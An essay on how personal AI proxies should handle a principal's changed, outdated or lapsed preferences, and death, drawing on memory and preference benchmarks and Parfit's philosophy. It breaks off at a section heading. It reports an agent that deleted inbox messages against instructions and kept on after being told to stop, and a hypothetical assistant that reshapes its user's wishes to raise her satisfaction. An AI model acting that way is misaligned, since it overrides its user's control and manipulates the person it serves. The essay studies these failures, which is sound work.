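# How personal AI proxies should act when their principal changes their mind or dies

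## What a personal AI proxy is and what can happen to its principal

A personal AI proxy is an AI agent that decides, acts or speaks for one person, called its principal. Lawyers and economists use the same word for anyone who has someone else act on their behalf. A proxy might answer letters, buy food or turn down an invitation, and it relies on stored information about what its principal wants.

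Principals change their preferences, some lose the ability to make decisions, and all eventually die, but the proxy software keeps running until somebody stops it. What a proxy should do after any of these events is a fairly new question for engineers. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over older versions of it, involving human agents and patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

### Ana and her proxy

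Ana, a hypothetical principal, is 70. Her proxy answers her mail, buys her groceries, gives $200 a month to a charity and keeps a note of her wishes about medical treatment.

The proxy's *preference model* is its stored or learned picture of what Ana wants. Some of it could be plain text that she typed in (no shellfish, no phone calls before ten), and some could be patterns learned from years of her mail and shopping. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page for its personal agents, called dots, describes the learned kind: the longer someone works with a dot, the more it learns about their preferences, their way of thinking and the quality of work they expect.

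A *standing instruction* is an order that the principal gives once and that holds until she withdraws it. The 200 dollars is one example, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives another, a dot that keeps watching apartment listings for something within the user's budget. Ana's grocery shopping combines a standing instruction, "buy food every Thursday", with choices of food that come from the preference model. Instructions and inferred preferences go wrong in different ways, because Ana knows she gave an instruction that she can withdraw, but she may have no idea that her proxy treats her as someone who skips family parties.

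Capable software becomes a proxy when someone gives it permission to act for them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a taxonomy of AI agents, calls this permission a mandate and defines it as an authorization that sets out what the agent may do on a person's behalf and that the person can revoke. The definition assumes the principal is able to revoke the mandate.

A preference model can also be wrong from the start, before its principal changes their mind. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them on household energy, a subject on which few people have firm views. Most participants came to think that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when Fell gave the people and the agents the same five scenarios separately, agreement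 between them was mixed, and the agents' answers were more uniform and more decisive. When someone has no settled view, it is hard to tell whether an agent is reporting a preference or helping to create one. This difficulty probably extends beyond household energy, though the study was small and covered only that topic.

### Predicting, acting for, speaking as

Predicting Ana means working out what she would choose. Acting for her means changing something in the world on her authority, such as by spending her money. Speaking as her means producing words that others will take for hers. A proxy that does one of these jobs well should not necessarily do the others.

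The jobs also have different standards of success. According to Fell, an agent that acts for someone succeeds if that person feels well served, and an agent that stands in as someone succeeds if it matches what they would actually say or do. (On this account, a personal preference agent acts for a person by standing in as them.) Only the first standard requires a living person, so a proxy could keep meeting the second for years after Ana's death by perfectly reproducing her old choices. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between agents that adjust to a real user as they interact and agents that take the user's profile as their own role. An agent of the second kind depends little on whether the user is still there.

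*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could use a persona's profile and history to predict what the persona would do next, one step at a time. The test covered 15,846 behaviours by 1,001 personas, and the best models of mid-2025 struggled. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. Better models will still be limited by their input, much of which the principal controls. A preference model built from a person's disclosures reflects what that person chose to reveal, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats this choice as a game in which people decide strategically how much to tell the AI that will represent them in a group.

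Most of the products act for people. OpenAI released Operator, its first agent, in January 2025, and it could order groceries and book flights through a web browser (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). By autumn 2026 it had several rivals. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta's agent, Muse, also plans trips. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* described Muse and dots as already popular with consumers when Anthropic previewed its own competitor in October. Google's Gemini makes phone calls. In Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, has it call two car dealerships at once, wait on hold and book a service, all in under five minutes. Users can set a hard cap on what Gemini spends. Products that people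 can already buy or get free could handle Ana's groceries and a good part of her mail.

It is a short step from acting for someone to speaking as them. On that call, Gemini told the dealership straight away that it was an AI, so it acted for Woodward without passing as Woodward. The journalist Casey Newton's case is less clear-cut. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newton's dot drafted an email to a lawyer and declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule. Newton could still decide whether to send the draft, but the refusal counted as his answer even though the dot wrote it. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes a more careful arrangement, the "twin agent", which gives colleagues an absent person's likely perspective but should never impersonate that person or commit actions on their behalf. Agents that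 imitate the dead, which Morris and Brubaker call generative ghosts, go furthest in speaking as someone.

For now, these products mostly leave consequential decisions to the user. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok Bot, Muse, Cue and dots and found the user still central to all of them. Muse, for instance, gets the user's permission before it sends a message or buys something. People seem to want this. All of Fell's participants began by preferring an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission, though some could see it earning more independence. Wu and colleagues' roadmap extends to agents that run a whole area of someone's life while the person audits afterwards. Even then, users can revise their goals and revoke the delegation, so the last safeguard at every level is a living person who can make up their mind.

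### Why instructions work while the principal is around

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of contracts to explain why so much depends on things outside the instruction itself. A complete contract would specify what the agent gets for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the formula that defines for an AI system how good each outcome is, has gaps for much the same reasons. They think designers should expect these gaps routinely, however good the engineering.

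They illustrate this with a robot that earns its reward by moving boxes across a room. The reward function includes nothing about vases, so the robot breaks one that is in its path. A human worker on the same written terms would walk round the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and the worker knows roughly what they are.

Parties who expect to know more later may deliberately leave a term open, planning to renegotiate it or let a court fill it. Ana's grocery order works similarly. She never told the proxy what to do when the shop runs out of her usual bread, so it asks her, or it guesses and she complains, and the next order is better. She also never told it to stop the donations if she died, because whenever she thought about stopping them, she pictured herself doing it.

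In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) build on the incomplete-contract view by arguing that the principal's continued presence fills the gaps. Oversight detects when the agent drifts, correction repairs the drift, and law and custom absorb whatever gets past both. They point out that the principal's presence ends at death.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that outside norms and institutions fill most of the gaps in an incomplete contract, and that going back to the principal is only one of several other ways to fill them. This matters a lot when the principal dies, because the proxy can no longer ask but still has some guidance from norms. A human housekeeper who hears that her employer has died needs no instruction to cancel the food order and ring the family. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that AI systems would need the same ability to recognise what a community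 would condemn, and in 2018 they treated it as a research programme. A language model of 2026 could very likely make the housekeeper's inference, provided that somebody told it about the death.

Day to day, though, a proxy relies mostly on its principal being there to ask, because asking is easy and the answer is so useful. When Ana says yes to a purchase, her answer is evidence that she wants the item, and it authorises the proxy to buy it. She is also the person the item is for.

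### What each event takes away

When a principal changes their mind, the preference model no longer matches them. The proxy still has its mandate and could clear the matter up by asking Ana. But it is hard to know when to ask, because a monthly payment doesn't show that the payer has lost interest in the cause.

Asking Ana also burdens her. Wu and colleagues propose scoring agents by an Agentic Oversight Index, AOI = U − λP, where U is the net value the agent delivers, P is the burden of supervising it, and λ is the weight given to that burden. Suppose one question to Ana adds c to P, and there is a probability p that she no longer wants to support the charity, in which case continuing the payments would reduce U by L. Asking then raises the expected score only if pL > λc. If the payments are small and Ana rarely changes her mind, that condition could fail for years, and a proxy that maximised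 the index would keep paying without asking her.

Loss of capacity is worse, because the proxy can still ask its principal but may not be able to rely on the answer. Capacity, in law and ethics, is the ability to understand and make a given decision, so Ana may be able to choose her supper but not to weigh up an operation. If her memory is failing, she may approve the proxy's usual request without understanding it, and the log will look exactly like last year's. Capacity can also fade slowly, with good mornings and bad evenings, so there may be no clear date when the proxy should have changed its behaviour. It can also return, for example when an infection clears or an anaesthetic wears off. Once Ana can't make decisions about her treatment, the note about treatment, unused for years, becomes the most important thing the proxy holds.

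After death there is nobody to ask. Monitoring and correction stop as well, and the proxy may have no sign that anything has happened. Hu and Fangting give the line to an imagined heir: "My father is dead and his agent has not noticed." Theirs is a work of speculative design about agents that hold their own money on blockchains, where the wallet keeps paying and no one has an off switch. Ana's proxy would be easier to stop, since it presumably runs on a company's servers and pays with a card that her bank can cancel. But the failure to notice carries over completely, and her groceries will arrive on Thursday. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who worries that agents may end up like space junk, satellites that people launched and then forgot, if there is no framework for who may turn them off. (The oversight index gives a strange result here, incidentally. P falls to zero, because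 nobody is supervising, while U measures value to a user who no longer exists.)

### Wishes, authority and interests

While Ana is well, her approval settles three questions at once, so they look like one. The questions are what she wants or wanted, whether the proxy still has authority to act, and whose interests the act serves.

Suppose Ana dies on the 3rd of the month, and the next 200 dollars is due on the 15th. In the spring, she told the proxy she hoped the charity would have the money for many more years. This is about as strong as evidence of her wishes can be. But under the common law, agency rests on the principal's consent and control, and an agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies. As for interests, the money now belongs to Ana's estate, so the payment would benefit the charity but reduce what her creditors or heirs receive. Philosophers disagree about whether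 Ana herself could still benefit from anything.

She would have wanted the payment made, but that doesn't authorize it. What she would have wanted may still matter a good deal to her heirs if they are deciding whether to continue the gift with their own money.

The answers change if the event is different. If Ana is alive but no longer wants to support the charity and hasn't said so, the proxy has full authority to make a payment she doesn't want. If she has dementia and tells the proxy to send 2,000 dollars this month, she is expressing a wish, perhaps a sincere one. But it is doubtful that she has the capacity to give that order, and she may need the money for her care.

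## When the proxy's model of the person is out of date

Ana's statements to her proxy, its inferences from her behaviour and the notes it keeps between conversations can all go out of date. A *stale preference* is one that remains in the preference model although the principal no longer holds it, and its stored entry looks the same as a current one.

### How each part goes stale

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways people reveal their preferences to an assistant: a direct statement, a passing mention in a conversation about something else, a hint (such as a metaphor or rhetorical question), and feedback on experiences that reveals a preference only across several conversations. The models tested followed preferences less well as the wording became more indirect and the conversation history grew longer. Direct statements are the easiest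 to store, but they can easily go out of date. For example, Ana says in March that she is off dairy, drifts back to eating cheese in June, and doesn't think to tell her assistant.

Behaviour is messier evidence. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what each user likes from a mixture of conversations and logs of browsing, ordering and reviewing, some of it deliberately misleading. Purchases depend on circumstances as well as taste. If Ana bought fish fingers every week while her grandson was staying and stopped when he left in September, she hasn't changed her mind. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates stable preferences from situational ones, which hold only in a particular context. A proxy that rewrote Ana's profile after every odd week would confuse the two. Once the proxy does the shopping, the order history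 also records its choices more than hers, so a wrong guess that she doesn't correct starts to look like a habit.

An agent usually finds a note by searching for text related to its current task, and *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may remain highly relevant, so the search keeps returning it. One change can also make several notes outdated at once. A new job may overturn assumptions about the commute and where to eat lunch, though nobody recorded that those notes depended on the old job. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes a test by Jung and colleagues of whether updates and deletions reach the entries that depend on them. Memory systems scored 3% on one such task and 1% on another.

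Unlike those changes, *value drift*, a gradual change in what the principal cares about, has no clear date, so there may be no single conversation that should have alerted the proxy. *Proxy drift*, a change in the proxy's own behaviour, is a separate problem. Ding and colleagues give the example of a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many purchases until the agent stops asking for confirmation. Updating the proxy's record of the user's preferences wouldn't fix this, because the user hasn't changed.

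### Forgetting, and failing to update

Suppose Ana once asked for restaurant tables upstairs, where it is quiet, and mentioned last month that she was having a knee replaced. If the proxy forgets her request, it might book a table by the bar. If it remembers the request but fails to infer that the stairs are now a problem, it will book upstairs. Grading the bookings only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish these failures. Better storage and search help with forgetting, but they don't help the proxy make the missing inference.

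An agent can also fail to use a preference that is in its context. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system tested on PrefEval, a benchmark of whether agents follow preferences that users stated earlier. When an agent received the full history, which always contained the preference, it followed the preference in 3.3% of cases. When the system instead put preferences in a short standing profile, the agent followed 64% of the ones it detected. This is an improvement, but anything that makes an agent more likely to follow stored preferences also makes it more likely to follow outdated ones.

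Most older benchmarks test whether an agent can recover what the user said. *STALE* (2026) tests whether a model can detect that a later remark has implicitly invalidated an earlier memory, including when the user's question assumes the old information is still true.

### HorizonBench

In *HorizonBench* (April 2026, revised November 2026), Li, Paranjape and colleagues measured the failure to update separately from forgetting. They first studied how often events in real people's lives change their everyday preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, rating 52 preferences (on food, crowds, risk, planning and so on) from one to seven. At each survey, participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated those six again. The dataset has 83,024 ratings. After 17.5% of the events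 that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points.

That percentage depends heavily on the threshold. It is 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four. Some of the movement must also be ordinary inconsistency. The participants were very different from Ana, since 159 of the 160 were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

The researchers used these estimates to set how often and how far preferences change in 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant, averaging about 4,300 turns. When a life event changes some of a user's preferences, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preferences. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick from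 five replies that all suit the question, only one of which fits her current preferences. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. The researchers generated each change before the conversations, so they know which reply is meant to be right. They couldn't have established this from real chats.

The benchmark includes only the 4,245 questions, out of about 45,000, that five models got wrong without seeing the history. The best of the 25 models then tested, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, which is possible because the filtering had removed questions whose answers were easy to guess.

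When models answered incorrectly, they chose the outdated reply slightly more often than chance would predict. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would land on the outdated one. The share was higher than that for all 25 models and averaged 29.2%. It also varied with which of three models had generated the histories, from 38.2% for OpenAI's o3 to 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two. The share rose to 54.3% when Li and colleagues loosened the filter, so the strict version may understate the problem. Still, staleness doesn't explain most of the low scores on HorizonBench, because models averaged only 27.9% on unchanged preferences and did just 2.7 points worse on changed ones.

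A smaller experiment better isolates the failure to update. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history (28.5% and 63.5%). When the researchers added one sentence in which the user states the change and the new preference, accuracy rose by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Gemini. Both models already had these conversations, so they had trouble inferring the new preference from the event the user had described. People can usually make this inference. Given the old preference and what the user had said about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 items, though they had far less to read than the models and knew which preference was in question. Even with the added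 sentence, Astra was wrong about half the time, so there are other weaknesses too.

Using search to replace the full history with the ten turns that best matched the question lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. This makes sense because someone talking about a diagnosis or a new job doesn't use the words that will later appear in a question about dinner.

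It is hard to say how much of this applies to Ana's actual proxy. The users are simulated, the researchers selected the questions for difficulty, and many of the conversations are emotional support, storytelling or romance. The model picks a reply from a list and never buys anything. So we can't infer much from the 52.8% about how often products go wrong, and Gemini's 63.5% on the smaller sample suggests that current models can score higher. A proxy can also ask its principal, which no model in the test could do. But real proxies are probably also much better at using a plain statement that something has changed than at inferring the change. If Ana's proxy reads that she is having a knee replaced, it would do well to check the preferences that a bad knee might affect.

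VitaBench 2.0 tests work closer to a proxy's. Its agents order deliveries and book travel for 56 simulated users whose preferences appear, lapse or shift between tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the models that ran without extended reasoning, succeeded in 45.6% of attempts when given the full history. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 26.7% of tasks. These scores depend on both tool use and knowledge of the user, so they don't show how many failures involved stale preferences.

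### When a passing remark becomes a rule

A stored preference can also be wrong on the day the proxy writes it down. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The paper calls sycophancy persistent when an agent saves the claim it agreed with and later relies on the note as trusted background. In one case, a user insists that people should catalogue all their belongings and never throw any away, a method the user calls Sentimental Archiving. The agent records in the user's profile that they prefer this method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

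Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks on each of sixteen models under two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Only the notes that the agent chose to write carried over from the first conversation to the second. Averaged across four measures, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Agents may save the claims they are most inclined to accept, which would explain part of this gap even if the notes had no effect. But the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by recording an opinion as a settled preference or a background fact.

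Newer models fail much less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. However, the latest generation still failed more often with a saved claim (40.8%) than without one (16.8%).

A proxy is supposed to rely on its principal's preferences, so some of the failures this benchmark counts would not be failures for Ana. The problem that matters for her is that the proxy can overstate a remark when saving it. She grumbles after a bad evening that she is done with parties, and the note says that she prefers to decline invitations. Taking the remark back in conversation may not be enough. Mao and colleagues tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, a retraction in conversation lowered failures on the same subject from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the saved note lowered them to 30.3%, but Ana can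 only ask for that if she knows the note exists.

### Benchmarks reward adherence

Most tests of personal agents score how faithfully an agent follows a stored preference. Ding and colleagues argue that the danger for agents that run for months is following a preference for too long, after it has spread beyond its original scope or lost its authority. They say no existing preference benchmark gives an agent credit for correctly setting aside a preference it used to follow. Developers tend to improve what benchmarks measure, so this gap could lead them to build agents that follow old preferences more and more reliably.

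Taken literally, the claim is slightly too strong. The survey covers both *STALE* and Memora, a benchmark that penalises reliance on obsolete memories. Chen and colleagues include preferences that lapse without a replacement, and HorizonBench counts how often a model picks the outdated reply. But in HorizonBench, at least, a model scores by finding the right new answer. It takes a different skill to recognise that the old reason for Ana's monthly gift has gone and to hold the payment until she has been in touch, and none of these benchmarks clearly tests that skill on its own.

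### How consistent the person is

Researchers can check a preference model by putting the same questions to the model and the person. They do this with *digital twins*, language models that receive a long record of one person's answers and then answer new questions as that person. But people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 people in the US and repeated 88 of the questions in a later survey. People matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72%. (Accuracy means that the two answers match on a yes-or-no question, and 1 minus the gap between them as a share of the scale on a numerical one.) *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the people's own figure. Toubia and colleagues also cite an earlier project by Park and colleagues, who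 built agents of over 1,000 people from interviews and reported a similar ratio of 85%, with people retested after two weeks. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran several other models on the Twin-2K-500 data and got between 67.8% and 72.0%, before dividing by people's own accuracy.

The retest is needed to interpret the proxy's 72% accuracy, because some of its errors may come from Ana's own inconsistency. If she answers a question one way in March and another way in April, no fixed prediction can match both. The retest also helps in judging whether the proxy is out of date, since one surprising reply is weak evidence that Ana has changed her mind on a subject where her answers vary anyway.

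A twin can still predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them on a retest. Suppose Ana picks tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, at random. Her choices on any two mornings match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a twin that always predicts tea is right 80% of the time.

A bigger problem with the 88% is that much of it comes from knowing what people in general say. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared twins with a rule that ignores the individual and predicts the average answer to each question. The rule beat the twins in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. They then looked only at how far each person departs from the average. Repeated answers in the Twin-2K-500 data suggested that 61.2% of the variation in these departures was stable and the rest was noise. The twins explained 5.28% of the variation, about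 9% of what a perfect predictor could have explained.

Most of the stable differences between people are specific to a question, like a fondness for jazz or a dislike of cilantro. A person's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of these question-specific differences, while the twins recovered about 10%. So something Ana said last month is probably much better evidence of what she wants than a model's guess from her general profile. That may not hold for something she said ten years ago, because the two surveys were typically about four weeks apart. The method also counts any real change of mind in those weeks as noise. Ahn and colleagues' comparisons included models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may do better.

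Giving a twin the date does little to update its model of the person. Zhang and Ma gave models dates and news from the COVID-19 pandemic and had them predict how people had answered questions at the time. Accuracy barely changed for most models, staying between 76.5% and 77.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### When to ask

As with the oversight index, a question is worth asking only when the expected loss from not asking exceeds the burden of asking. The chance of a lapse grows with time, and a simple model with illustrative numbers shows what this implies.

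Take a preference with two possible states, such as wanting to support the charity or not, and suppose that it flips at a rate of 0.05 a month in either direction. Let q be the chance that the preference is still what Ana last said it was, t months ago. Flips away reduce q at a rate of 0.05q, and flips back raise it at 0.05(1 − q), so dq/dt = 0.05 − 0.1q. Since q starts at 1, the solution is

q(t) = (1 + e^(−0.1t))/2.

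This gives 95% after a month and 65% after a year. In the long run the figure approaches 50%, where the proxy can learn nothing from her old statement.

Suppose asking a question does 5 units of harm and a wrong action does L units, so the proxy should ask when (1 − q)L > 5. If L is 100, the chance of a lapse has to pass 5%, which takes about a month. If L is 20, the threshold is 25%, which takes about seven months. If L is 10, the threshold is 50%, which the chance of a lapse never passes, so the proxy would keep acting on the preference forever without asking, even when it was about as likely to have lapsed as not.

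That "never" depends on two assumptions. The first is that people return to their old preferences as easily as they leave them. If those who lose interest in a charity never return, the chance of a lapse is 1 − e^(−0.05t), and asking is worthwhile after about 14 months even when L is 10. The second is that only one payment counts. Ana gives every month, so one answer can guide many payments, although it becomes less useful as she has time to change her mind again. Suppose each wrong month loses 10, and compare asking once now with never asking. The expected loss avoided over all later months is about 10.5 times the loss avoided on one payment, so asking is worthwhile after one month.

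The constant rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Ding and colleagues cite a study, DynamicMem, in which people's attributes, habits and preferences drift on different timelines in response to outside events, so no single rate of decay fits them all. The survey behind HorizonBench gives a rough idea of how much an event can change preferences. In the 17.5% of events that counted as changing preferences, an average of 2.6 of the six linked ratings moved by three points or more. Any one linked preference therefore has a nearly 8% chance of changing within two weeks of an event, which is above the 5% threshold for a loss of 100, though part of that figure surely reflects inconsistency in the ratings. On these numbers, a proxy that learns of such an event should ask about the important things right away, however recently Ana last confirmed them.

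The burden of asking also varies with the number of questions. If the proxy had 200 preferences to check every month, Ana would get six or seven questions a day and would soon say yes without reading them. The calculation also depends on her answer settling the question. It may not if she is inconsistent or has lost capacity, or if her new wish conflicts with an earlier one that she meant to be binding.

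Current agents would struggle to follow such a rule. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone for a user. They completed between 77.5% and 91.6% of the required actions but succeeded fully on only 26.2% to 47.7% of tasks, partly because they were bad at recognising when to ask. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's historically preferred option was unavailable. When the user's preferences had changed, they carried out the actions about as well as usual but matched the user's wishes less often. A proxy like that would check with Ana if the shop ran out of her usual bread, but would keep paying the charity without asking whether she still wanted to.

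## Which preferences count when a person changes

In January, Ana tells her proxy to stop ordering cakes because her doctor is worried about her blood sugar. In March, she tells it to order one. Proxies often miss unstated changes, but this one has recorded both instructions correctly, and Ana is capable of making this decision herself. The proxy has to choose between two clear instructions from the same person.

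### The case for the latest wish

The obvious policy is to follow the latest order that Ana gave with capacity. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The proxy may act for Ana only because she authorised it.
2. As long as she has capacity, she can withdraw any instruction she has given.
3. When she knowingly gives an order that conflicts with an earlier one, she withdraws the earlier one as far as they conflict.
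4. The proxy has no authority of its own to uphold an instruction that she has withdrawn.

So the proxy should buy the cake. Ana may be making a mistake, but she has the right to replace her January order with her March one, even if the March order is less wise.

Most of the disagreement is about whether Ana can withdraw any instruction. The premise that she can fits a view of promises that the philosopher Derek Parfit describes in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). He writes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release someone from a commitment to them, whatever its content. If that view is right, it makes no difference whether Ana added "even if I ask you to" in January, because she can release the proxy from that as well.

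### Testing it on different kinds of change

The argument works best for an explicit retraction. If Ana says that her blood sugar is back to normal and she wants cakes again, the January order no longer applies. But software may not comply. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A retraction therefore needs a mechanism outside the model that can block its actions.

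If Ana asks for a cake for Saturday because it is her grandson's birthday, she is making a one-off exception to her order to leave cakes out of the weekly shop. The two orders conflict only on Saturday, so the proxy should buy one cake and otherwise keep following the old order. When she doesn't say how far an order extends, the proxy has to ask or guess.

Some apparent changes of mind are just inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to start deciding in a simpler way, using fewer facts about the patients, while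 others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow legitimate changes in moral judgment and ignore the noise, but the two are hard to distinguish using only a person's choices.

For a hard decision that Ana can't reverse, it makes sense to ask her again on another day. Suppose she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. The majority of three answers then matches her usual one 89.6% of the time, since 0.8³ + 3(0.8² × 0.2) = 0.896.

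When Ana is tempted, she holds both wishes at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A craving at eleven at night can outweigh a health goal that she hasn't given up. Economists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + kD) now. Let k be 1, and suppose that cake tonight is a reward of size 6 and feeling well tomorrow is a reward of size 10. Tonight she prefers the cake, because it is worth 6 and feeling well is worth 10/2 = 5. Ten days ago she would have preferred feeling well, which was then worth 10/12 = 0.83, while the cake was worth 6/11 = 0.55. She hasn't learned anything new since then, and her preference reversed only because the cake got closer. But a craving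 doesn't take away her capacity, and plenty of competent adults order cake late at night, so by the argument above the proxy should buy it.

A person's values may drift gradually without prompting them to give a new order. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that a person's higher-level goals can change a lot over months, while most methods of training and testing language models assume fixed preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that older people increasingly prioritise emotional well-being and close relationships. Ana might slowly come to care more about enjoying meals with her family than about living as long as possible. Until she says so, her latest wish is still the one from January, so a proxy that follows it will get the wrong result unless it asks her. Once she orders cake, the drift is a reason to take that order seriously.

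A *transformative experience*, as the philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term, changes what a person cares about and teaches them something they couldn't have learned without having it. Becoming a parent is the standard example. If Ana's grandson comes to live with her for good, she may stop minding phone calls before ten and start caring about schools. The proxy should then follow her new preferences. But while she is still deciding whether to take him in, her old preferences are a poor guide to whether she will be glad she did. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on Paul to argue that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. A proxy would do this if it declined Ana's first meeting with a social worker because she likes quiet mornings.

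The argument is weakest when the proxy caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. Her latest wish is sincere and competent, but it is a result of the assistant's influence.

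This kind of influence is realistic. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given a few demographic facts about the people it was trying to persuade, did better than human persuaders in 64.4% of cases. In another, short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Many people would welcome the second result, so a rule that a proxy must never change its principal's mind would be too simple.

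### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known case of a conflict between past and present wishes, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

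If someone asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, the friend may refuse later requests because addiction clouds judgment. Extreme pain and extraordinary temptation can do the same. That is why Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. But Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the Russian's judgment. If his wife believes a person of sound mind can always release her from a promise, she can refuse him only if she thinks he is, in some sense, no longer the man to whom she made the promise.

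Parfit finds this understandable. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and the psychological connections (of memory, intention and character) can be strong or weak. When they are weak enough, we can describe one life as a series of successive selves, as a historian might divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. The wife made her promise to the young man, and it resembles a promise made to someone who has since died to help his children, from which nobody can release us. Parfit thinks the Complex View makes her refusal more plausible, though he doesn't think it proves that she must refuse.

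Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit's own principles undermine the wife's refusal. Parfit holds that one self cannot bind another by a promise. But if the middle-aged man is a new self, the estates are his inheritance, and the young man had no right to sign them away. The wife is also some twenty years older, and if she is a new self too, she never made the promise. More likely, both have changed only in part. The husband still has many of the memories, traits and projects of the man she married, which give him some entitlement to release her from the promise.

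Beck's point about the inheritance creates a dilemma for anyone who wants the proxy to enforce the January order. If Ana has become a different person since January, the person who gave the order has only a weak claim over what Ana eats now. If she is still the same person, she can withdraw the order.

People constrain their later selves all the time, by spending money or having children, and if the Russian had already owned the land at twenty-five, he could have given it away without asking his wife for a promise. But a proxy with a standing order is in the wife's position, because it is waiting to do something that the later person can still stop.

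The point about the wife's own changes matters less for software. A proxy could keep an order unchanged for forty years while the woman who gave it grows old, and it would enforce the order very reliably even after every reason for it had gone.

### Binding oneself in advance

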